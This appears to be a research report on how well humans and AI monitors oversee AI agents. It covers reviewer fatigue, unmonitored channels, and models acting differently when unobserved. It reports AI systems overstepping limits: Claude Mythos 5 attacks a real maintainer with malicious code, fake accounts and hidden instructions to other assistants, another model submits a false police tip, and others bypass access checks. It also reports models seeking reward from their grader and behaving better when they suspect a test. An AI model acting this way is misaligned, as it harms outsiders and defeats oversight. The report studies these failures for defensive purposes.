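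The study can measure the decline but not how many violations inspectors miss when they are fresh. The decline is mild compared with the differences in the rare-target experiments, perhaps because food inspectors usually find violations. Inspectors also become stricter after finding more violations. In the draft, each additional violation at one business raised the number cited at the next by 1.5 percent.

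### People who review agents for a living

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Over 11,429 reviews in seven months, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the reviewers' first tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in their last tenth. Written comments on the code fell by 22 percent, and the reviewers who became more approving were generally the ones who commented less. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

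Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best. Another possibility is that the agents improved. All the main agents received updates during the study. If their code contained fewer mistakes, reviewers were right to approve more and comment less. The researchers had no measure of how many faults got through, which they would need to tell the two explanations apart.

Interviews give a better idea of how such reviewers work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running. Afterwards, many treated its plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the changes for anything odd. Some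 trusted the agent most on work they knew little about, such as code that used an unfamiliar software library.

One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Most of the developers gave their agents small tasks, which made skimming less risky than it would be with an agent that works for hours. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, but the interviewees were heavy users at well-equipped companies, and less experienced people probably check less well.

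Specialists whose job is to check alarms can fail too, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did when they dismissed correct flags on training environments. Faulty environments were common, so rarity does not explain their mistakes well. The backlog that led to the month-long freeze is a more likely cause. Anthropic has not said how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed, so outsiders can't tell whether they made a few errors or got a large share of their decisions wrong.

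### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy is to ask people less often and give them more to judge each time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with a single decision on a plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval twice, first of its plan and then of the finished code. The second check matters because an agent may depart from its plan, and the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study tended to assume that it had not.

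A person making a larger decision also needs the right facts. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of presenting such requests. It divided 80 volunteers into four groups, and each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

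| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

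More information clearly helped. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the margin of error includes no difference. Even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. They would probably miss a larger share at work, where almost no requests are unsafe.

Better prompts also take longer. At 33 seconds each, 200 requests a day would take nearly two hours, so an organisation can use them only if software decides the routine cases. People then see fewer requests, and a larger share of these should be refused, which should help them stay alert. But people never see the cases that the software decides wrongly, so this remedy depends on the software's miss rate.

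### Planted cases

Planted cases can test human reviewers as well as AI monitors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss them take a break, change tasks or get more training. Airports already use similar tests, in which software projects a fake weapon or explosive onto the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

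Planted cases may also improve attention by making targets less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10 percent of the 250 real images contained a T. The students found more of the Ts in the real images when the researchers added 50 test images and gave feedback on each, and false alarms stayed rare. Several other remedies had failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at.

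But the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both T and O, test images of one letter helped them much less in finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that the students had learned to look for the shapes they saw most often in the tests, and they did not search more of each image. A reviewer who often sees planted data leaks may therefore get better at spotting leaks but not sabotage. To avoid this, an organisation would need to plant many kinds of harm and keep adding new ones.

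Planting cases is also not clearly better than having two people read every case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases caught no more cancers than double reading. But double reading doubles the work, while Becker and colleagues' test images increased it by a fifth.

High scores on planted cases can be misleading. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the fake threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners. The figures come from different tests at different places, but such a gap could arise partly because fake images are easier to spot. The airport study had 51 screeners look for visual flaws and implausible scenes in 600 fake images. An AI developer could face the same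 problem if its planted transcripts read differently from real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and managers might use the results to judge staff rather than to improve the work. Reviewers who fear a bad score may also start refusing anything doubtful. That would raise their catch rate but make them less useful, so the tests also need harmless cases.

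### Rotation and limits per shift

Breaks help with long watches. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of research since Mackworth, describes an experiment in which people responded more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes but improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' code, and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person, but they tested neither measure. Rotation also takes time, since newcomers have to learn the project first.

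Another reason to rotate people is to preserve their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that reviewers lose the ability to judge work they no longer do themselves, and should regularly practise without AI, as pilots practise without autopilot. This is plausible, but the loss it describes happens over months or years, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed within a single session.

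A strict limit per shift may improve each check only slightly while greatly reducing the number of problems found. NACCHO's *The Impact of Food Safety Inspectors' Schedules and Violations*, a notice from the association of American local health departments, relays a recommendation to cap inspectors at one or two visits a day. If an inspector cites 2.4 violations on the first visit and 3.15 percent fewer with each visit after that, five visits produce about 11.3 citations and two produce about 4.7. Under a two-visit cap, the department would need more than twice as many inspectors to find as many violations. It would do better to keep the five visits and put the riskiest business first.

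A workload cap makes more sense where judgment falls off faster, as it may have in Anthropic's experiment. Even there, if testers had stopped before they tired, they would have caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6. Limits such as those Reid and colleagues propose can keep good reviewers from getting worse, but they can't make people good at a task they do badly from the start.

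### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be how often people catch planted cases while doing their real jobs at their normal workload. No large AI developer appears to have published this for the staff who handle its alarms. Anthropic's experiment measured hired testers, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw far too many unsafe requests to reflect normal work, and Yu and colleagues could not tell which approvals were mistakes.

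A developer could collect these figures with little effort. In the earlier example, 11 reviewers read about 10,000 flags a month, or roughly 45 each per working day. If the developer planted 300 harmful transcripts in one month, the share of harmful flags would rise from 0.09 to 3 percent, and reviewers would probably become more alert. Planting 30 a month instead would keep the share at about 0.4 percent, and after ten months the developer would know the catch rate to within about 6 percentage points. If it kept planting cases after that, any added alertness would become part of the reviewers' normal performance.

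The developer should also randomly assign reviewers different workloads, for example 20 flags a day for some and 45 for others, and publish each group's results, including the share of harmless cases it wrongly escalated. If both groups catch most of the planted cases, more alarms and more reviewers are worth paying for. If only the group with the lighter workload does well, a cap on daily flags is justified. If both groups miss most of the planted cases, the developer should spend its money on clearer evidence for reviewers, software that blocks dangerous actions, and agents with fewer permissions.

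## Can the monitors see the deployments that matter?

Even a perfect reviewer can judge only the cases they receive. Inspectors who target by risk rank the sites on their list, auditors check the records their client keeps, and an AI monitor reads the transcripts someone has connected to it. None of these methods can detect a risky activity that is on no list and in no log, even with heavier fines or more alert reviewers. Only complaints and tips can reveal activity that officials did not know to look for, and they depend on someone noticing it.

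The small share of traffic that monitors miss can contain much of the harm. Suppose a developer's monitors never see 2 percent of its traffic, and harm is 50 times as common there as elsewhere. The unseen traffic then contributes 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit of harm and the rest contributes 0.98, so just over half of all harm is in the unseen traffic. If harm were equally common everywhere, only 2 percent of it would be there. The developer could truthfully report 98 percent coverage in both cases.

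### Eleven months of contractor traffic

Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report.

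The cause was a single flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received nothing from these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic concedes that someone who wanted to build such a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer (a person paid to try to make a model misbehave).

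The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

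This is good evidence that contractors did not misuse the models on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about a single malicious red-teamer, because staff did not read most of the flagged red-teaming transcripts, where a dangerous request would look normal.

Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report, so an auditor who checked every claim in the report would have missed the omission. The company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and believes there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

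Anthropic learned of another problem on the same platforms only through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, and the route had been open for several weeks. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Searching old test transcripts

The 2026 break-ins occurred in cybersecurity tests, most of which Anthropic had reviewed only by sampling transcripts afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, knew that internet access was open. Anthropic began searching for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. By the next day it had found three, the earliest from April.

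More sampling would probably not have found the three incidents. They involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, or one in 23,500. A random 1 percent sample would have had a 6 percent chance of including any of the six. To have an even chance of seeing one, staff would have had to review about 11 percent of the runs, or about 15,000, and they would also have had to recognise it as an incident.

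The open internet connection would have been easier to find than the break-ins, because it could affect many runs in which nothing went wrong. If 5 percent of runs had such a connection, checking 60 random runs would have had a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Reviewers can therefore find a fault in the setup with a far smaller sample than they would need to find the harm it makes possible.

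Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those of its cybersecurity testing team, many other evaluations and logs from training. The wider search first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. At 25 cents per transcript, the price of a strong monitor in the earlier example, the closer reading would have cost $2.3 million.

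The wider search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and the people who designed this one already knew what those incidents looked like.

Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reading them. In September, the office complained that the company had not answered. The logs would show any connection to the outside, regardless of what the model wrote about being in a simulation.

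### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page had a form for tips about the case. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms.

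The tip went to spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police, who had not noticed it either, called the delay unacceptable.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) attributes the late discovery to the order of Anthropic's transcript review, which began with cybersecurity tests and ended with "lower-risk" tasks. Starting with the tests most likely to cause harm was reasonable. But an agent that can submit text to any website can affect many sites, even if its task is on a harmless subject, and ranking tasks by permissions would have put such a task much nearer the front. The search of 481 million transcripts that Anthropic described on 9 September had not revealed the tip. The search may have left out this task, or the tip may have been classed as too minor to report.

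Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August, according to Novaknown. The department processed none of them. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents submitted them after practice versions of the site failed to load. By August, Anthropic had already stopped its cybersecurity tests once because models had reached real systems, but similar problems continued in another kind of test.

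Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases, such as models that got around a fee or an access token requirement to reach data. The company considers all of them much less severe than the break-ins. That seems right about the harm done, but it was partly luck that the tip went to spam.

### Hiring software in New York City

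Public authorities can have even less information. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, regulates software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Mayuga (2025), who heads the city agency that enforces the law, told the city council that employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit.

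In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that the agency received two complaints in those two years. It also reports that the agency checked 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same 32. Another vendor's page, Bryq's *NYC Local Law 144*, says the agency identified no violations. The two accounts may differ because the one problem never became a formal finding.

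The comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, and operators sent only three of them to the right place. If real callers fared no better, the two complaints received would mean about eight people had tried to complain, still very few for a city of eight million. Better call handling would do little about the larger obstacle, which is that applicants often do not know that software has screened them (comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

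The comparison shows how much the agency missed at the 32 companies it examined. It does not cover employers that neither group examined. According to the press release, the agency had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18, fewer than 5 percent, had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that the law requires for job applicants. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law, doesn't use hiring software, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software. Because the law leaves employers much discretion over that decision, they in effect choose whether to appear on the list that the city inspects.

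The agency has accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and more checks on its own initiative. Those checks will reach more violators only if officials also look at employers that have posted nothing.

### Testing before release

Monitors don't see some activity because the law exempts it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins happened during tests of this sort, and it is unclear whether a simulated test becomes a real-world one when a model reaches the internet by mistake. The exemption would not obviously apply to the case in the Philadelphia tip, because Anthropic was already selling Claude Haiku 4.5.

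The exemption is sensible because governments want developers to test their models thoroughly, and developers might run fewer experiments if each one had to meet product rules. But developers also switch off safeguards during tests to measure what a model can do, so the exemption covers the runs in which models are least restrained. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which internet access was deliberately on and Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

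A lawmaker could keep the exemption for experiments but require companies to report any effect on outsiders. After the visa applications came to light, the White House demanded that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional", according to Cross. But such a duty, like the American reporting deadlines, takes effect only once a company knows of an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says Anthropic's account of its search shows in detail how expensive it is to find out.

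The effort required is a weaker excuse for not searching than this suggests, because Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting. The law could also require developers to search by a deadline, for example by checking their test transcripts for contact with outside systems within 30 days of each test.

Contracts can provide some of the same oversight. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to run a monitor that alerts a person if the model goes beyond its task. These requirements are useful, but the company has to find out whether its partners follow them.

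### Where the failures were

Anthropic's known failures have something in common.

| Where the problem occurred | Why Anthropic did not see it | Time until Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor platforms | One setting turned off both blocking and logging | Up to 11 months |
| Contractors' misuse of a key | They used models outside their assigned work | Several weeks |
| Cybersecurity tests | Staff thought the tests were offline and reviewed only samples | Up to about 7 months |
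| Tasks on random websites | Staff considered them lower risk and reviewed them last | 72 days |

In these cases, the trouble was in places that staff had exempted, forgotten or ranked last. No monitor read the transcript at the time and misjudged it. Monitoring would not always have been enough, though, since Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation. According to Casar's letter, one OpenAI team did see the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody escalated the matter.

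The pattern may partly reflect where Anthropic searched. It samples some of its ordinary internal traffic at a rate of 0.02 percent, so many violations there could still be undiscovered. The cases also come mostly from one company that chose to publish them. thezvi found Anthropic's August report moderately reassuring, assuming the company was not leaving out the worst. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so other developers may have larger gaps.

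Still, there is good reason to expect the same pattern elsewhere, because people usually exempt an activity when the normal rules interfere with it. Red-teamers need answers to dangerous questions, and cybersecurity testers need a model that will carry out attacks. Harmful output is therefore likely to be more common in exempted traffic than in ordinary traffic, as in the example where 2 percent of traffic accounted for half of the harm.

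### Registers, separate logs and random searches

The simplest remedy is a register in which organisations have to list their AI deployments. It gives inspectors a starting point, but New York's experience suggests that organisations with something to hide will stay off it. A city could check its register against the customer lists of companies that sell hiring software, and write to every employer that bought a tool but posted no audit. This check would miss employers that built their own tools. A register of individual agents would go out of date within hours, so it makes more sense to list the organisations that run agents and the most powerful permissions those organisations grant them.

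Developers could fix the contractor gap inexpensively by making sure that no setting can turn off both logging and blocking. Red-teamers may need blocking turned off, but they rarely need their work to go unrecorded. Staff can check the logging by sending a harmless test request through each channel every day and confirming that it reaches the log. The contractor platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day, none of which reached the log, and a test request on the first day could have revealed the problem.

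Daily tests work only for channels that someone remembers. To find forgotten ones, a developer can compare the amount of text its servers produce with the amount in its logs. If the servers produced 100 billion tokens yesterday and the logs account for 97 billion, the other 3 billion came through a channel that nobody records. Anthropic is already building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, and this comparison would show whether those controls work.

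Logs are useful only if they are kept until someone knows what to look for. lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes a rule that Anthropic will keep all traffic on its most capable class of models for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company. This partly solves the problem of contracts under which a developer keeps no records. But a 30-day limit would have been too short to find the Philadelphia tip, and would have preserved only about the last eleventh of the contractor traffic.

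Longer storage also raises privacy concerns. One user in the thread objects that, with a coding agent, "all traffic" can mean a customer's entire code. A developer could reasonably keep records of its own tests and contractors for several years and records of customer traffic for a much shorter time, since its internal tests raise fewer privacy concerns and caused most of the problems described here.

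Random sampling can catch traffic that registers and logging rules miss, provided that reviewers draw the sample from the servers' complete output. A sample from the monitors' own feed would have contained no contractor traffic. If 2 percent of all transcripts come through an unmonitored channel, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Software can then check whether each sampled transcript also appears in the monitoring log, without anyone judging the content.

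Monitoring output on a developer's servers doesn't cover models that people download and run on their own machines. For those models, a regulator has to rely on visits, complaints and evidence of harm.

### Measuring the unseen share

Officials can compare two separately compiled lists of deployments to estimate how many are on neither, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a city's register names 400 employers that use hiring software, vendors' customer lists name 300, and 120 are on both. The register contains 40 percent of the vendors' listed customers. If it also contains 40 percent of all employers that use the software, there are 400 / 0.4 = 1,000 such employers. The register and the vendors' lists together name 580, so 420 are on neither.

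This calculation assumes that being on one list makes an employer no more likely to be on the other. But careful employers probably both register and buy from well-known vendors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The same method could test a developer's searches. METR's investigation of the break-ins could provide a comparison if its staff searched other transcripts without seeing Anthropic's findings, then reported how many of the problems they found were already known to Anthropic.

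A random survey would give a more reliable answer for deployers. New York could draw 600 employers from its tax records, which include even firms that disclose no AI, and ask each what software it uses in hiring. If 100 of them used a tool that the law covers and only 20 of those had posted an audit, the unseen share would be 80 percent, give or take 8 points. Officials would have to examine the software themselves in at least some cases, because an employer that hides a tool from applicants may also hide it from a survey.

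Developers could publish what share of their models' total output each monitor can reach, along with what reviewers find in a random sample of the rest. If 200,000 transcripts a month fall outside every monitor and reviewers find no serious violations in a random 3,000 of them, there could plausibly still be up to 200 serious violations a month. To narrow that range, the developer would have to have more transcripts read or, preferably, connect the unmonitored channel to a monitor.

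## Does behaviour stay the same when nobody is watching?

Reviewers who read 400 cases out of a million learn about the rest only if the rest are similar. Suppose they find 4 violations. If the unread cases are similar, they contain about 10,000 violations. If firms or models commit violations three times as often when they expect no check, the unread cases contain about 30,000, and the reviewers would still find 4.

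The five views differ here because they make different assumptions about the cases nobody reads. Rare inspections depend on firms fearing that they will be inspected next. Audits and tests of a shared model depend on behaviour during the check matching behaviour at other times. An AI monitor that reads everything leaves no unread cases where it runs, but a model may still act differently where the monitor is absent.

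### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The best evidence on firms and local governments comes from American air monitoring, because for years anyone could look up the days on which many monitors would be off. The EPA let many sites measure particle pollution every sixth day because this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. It published the dates for each coming year. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013, on both monitored and unmonitored days.

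Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level for five days and dropped sharply on the sixth, when it was measured. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the same schedule but checked pollutants with no legal limit. When 490 sites closed, the gap around them disappeared. Weather does not follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is almost certainly the cause.

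The average gap was small, but it exceeded 7 percent when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit. There was no gap when the air had been clean. A county that breaks the limit must impose costly controls on its factories and can lose federal road funding, so the response came when a bad reading would have been most expensive.

Local governments seem to have played a part. They were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy. Factories would have found it hard to coordinate the response alone, since they seldom see the previous month's readings.

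The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later examined the same problem. It found that at sites that measured every third day, fine-particle pollution was on average 9 percent higher on their days off. Zou had found a gap of less than 0.3 percent at such sites, too small to distinguish from zero. The two analyses used different measures of pollution, and the true size of the effect is uncertain. Still, 18 percent of the sites with worse air on their days off would have gone from meeting the limit to breaking it if the regulator had counted the extra pollution.

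The inspector general recommended sharing the schedule only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and regularly comparing the monitors' readings with independent measurements. The EPA agreed to both. The independent measurements are more promising. If Zou is right about local governments, keeping the schedule from the public will achieve little, because the agencies that run the monitors will still know the dates.

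### Cars that recognised the test

From model year 2009, some Volkswagen diesel cars had software that detected when the car was undergoing an emissions test and switched on the full emission controls only then. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Even if regulators had tested every car in the laboratory without warning, every car would have passed, because the software detected the test itself and Volkswagen did not need to know the date.

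DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. The EPA then told carmakers it would add checks for such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Keeping the dates secret would have helped with the air monitors, but when a product can recognise a test, the regulator has to measure it in ordinary use or make the test look like ordinary use.

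### What secret dates change

Suppose a plant saves €1,000 on each day it runs without filters. A regulator measures its emissions one day in six and fines it €9,000 for a violation. If the plant knows the dates, it runs the filters only on those days and is never fined. The regulator records perfect compliance, although the plant breaks the rule five days out of six. If the dates are secret, the same number of visits creates an expected fine of €1,500 for each day without filters. That is more than the €1,000 saved, so by Becker's condition the plant runs the filters every day.

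Secret dates also help when the fine is too low. At €3,000, the expected fine is only €500, so the plant never uses its filters. The regulator discovers this on its first visit and knows it needs a higher fine or more visits. With announced dates, it would have believed its policy was working.

An auditor that steps up its checks after a suspicious result still needs to keep its schedule secret. Burnat and Davidson simulated a company that reports figures to an auditor, and tested a rule that made the auditor check every later round once it found a large enough discrepancy. A company that knew the basic schedule reported honestly whenever an audit was due, so the extra audits never began.

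A company that knows how many audits to expect can also work out when they are over. If an auditor visits in 4 randomly chosen months out of 12, the company knows after the fourth visit that it won't be audited again that year, which leaves an average of 1.6 months with no risk of an audit. If the auditor instead has a one-third chance of visiting each month, regardless of earlier visits, every month carries some risk and the average number of visits is still four.

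Reviewers can wait until the work is done to choose which dates of an AI system's logs to check, but a company can still leave gaps in those logs, as some local governments may have done with air quality data. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, compared shutdowns at more than 1,300 air monitors with the dates of pollution warnings. A monitor in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on warning days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with similar patterns. An AI regulator could similarly check whether gaps in a company's logs coincide with days when the company had reason to expect trouble, such as the launch of a new agent.

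### The July incident, replayed

A fine harms a company, and its managers can anticipate it, but a model has no money to lose. The model's behaviour depends on its training and on the instructions and information it receives during a task. A fine can therefore change that behaviour only if it leads the developer to retrain the model or leads someone to restrict it.

Even information about harm may have little effect. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran the test described earlier, in which Claude Mythos 5 had open internet access and had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's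 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access to find out what would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would do harm.

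With about four added facts about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore greatly reduced attacks, which the facts alone had not done, although with only 25 runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 percent. Relying on a model to work out who might get hurt is much riskier for a deployer than stating the limits and enforcing them in software.

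A model's statements about harm can also depend on its audience. In Anthropic's study of its own break-ins, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Newer models and the suspicion of a test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, but a model could also attack an outsider, such as the maintainer of a public software project. The researchers also read the models' reasoning to see why they held back.

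| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
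| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than that of Claude Opus 5.5, because GPT-5.5 might attack where doing so is easier.

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Models can act differently when they believe someone is testing them, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

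A model that suspects a scenario is fake could look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, it might be more careful with real people. But Mythos 5 also described its victim as simulated when the victim was real, so a developer cannot safely dismiss an attack on the grounds that the model thought it was harmless.

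Results also vary greatly between tests. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious break-in, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found rates of 1 percent or less for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's exercise could not be solved within its limits, which probably made the models more likely to exceed them. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these models would attack outsiders in ordinary use, and Anthropic says that designing tests that represent deployment is an open research problem.

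### Training a model to please its grader

Reinforcement learning, a common training method, could cause some of this difference between tests and real use. A program called a grader scores the model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developer intended or whatever the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

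In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer prefers. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents because a model that read the grader's preference in its instructions might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

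They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model from late in training was more honest than the earlier version if it had learned that honesty was rewarded, and much less honest otherwise. On coding tasks, it also increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little, so it was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

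The versions in this experiment came from a run without safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may behave differently. The researchers varied what the grader rewarded but did not test what happens when no grader is present. They argue that nothing would then tie the behaviour of this kind of model to what its developers intend. That is plausible, but how badly it would behave is still unknown.

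Sparse monitoring depends largely on whether such a model can tell when a monitor is present. If it treats every transcript as one that a monitor might score, even rare reviews could keep it in line. If it can recognise unmonitored work, its good record in monitored work is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A flawed monitor adds another problem, because the model has learned to produce what looks right to the monitor, even if it is wrong.

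### Penalties and audits as training signals

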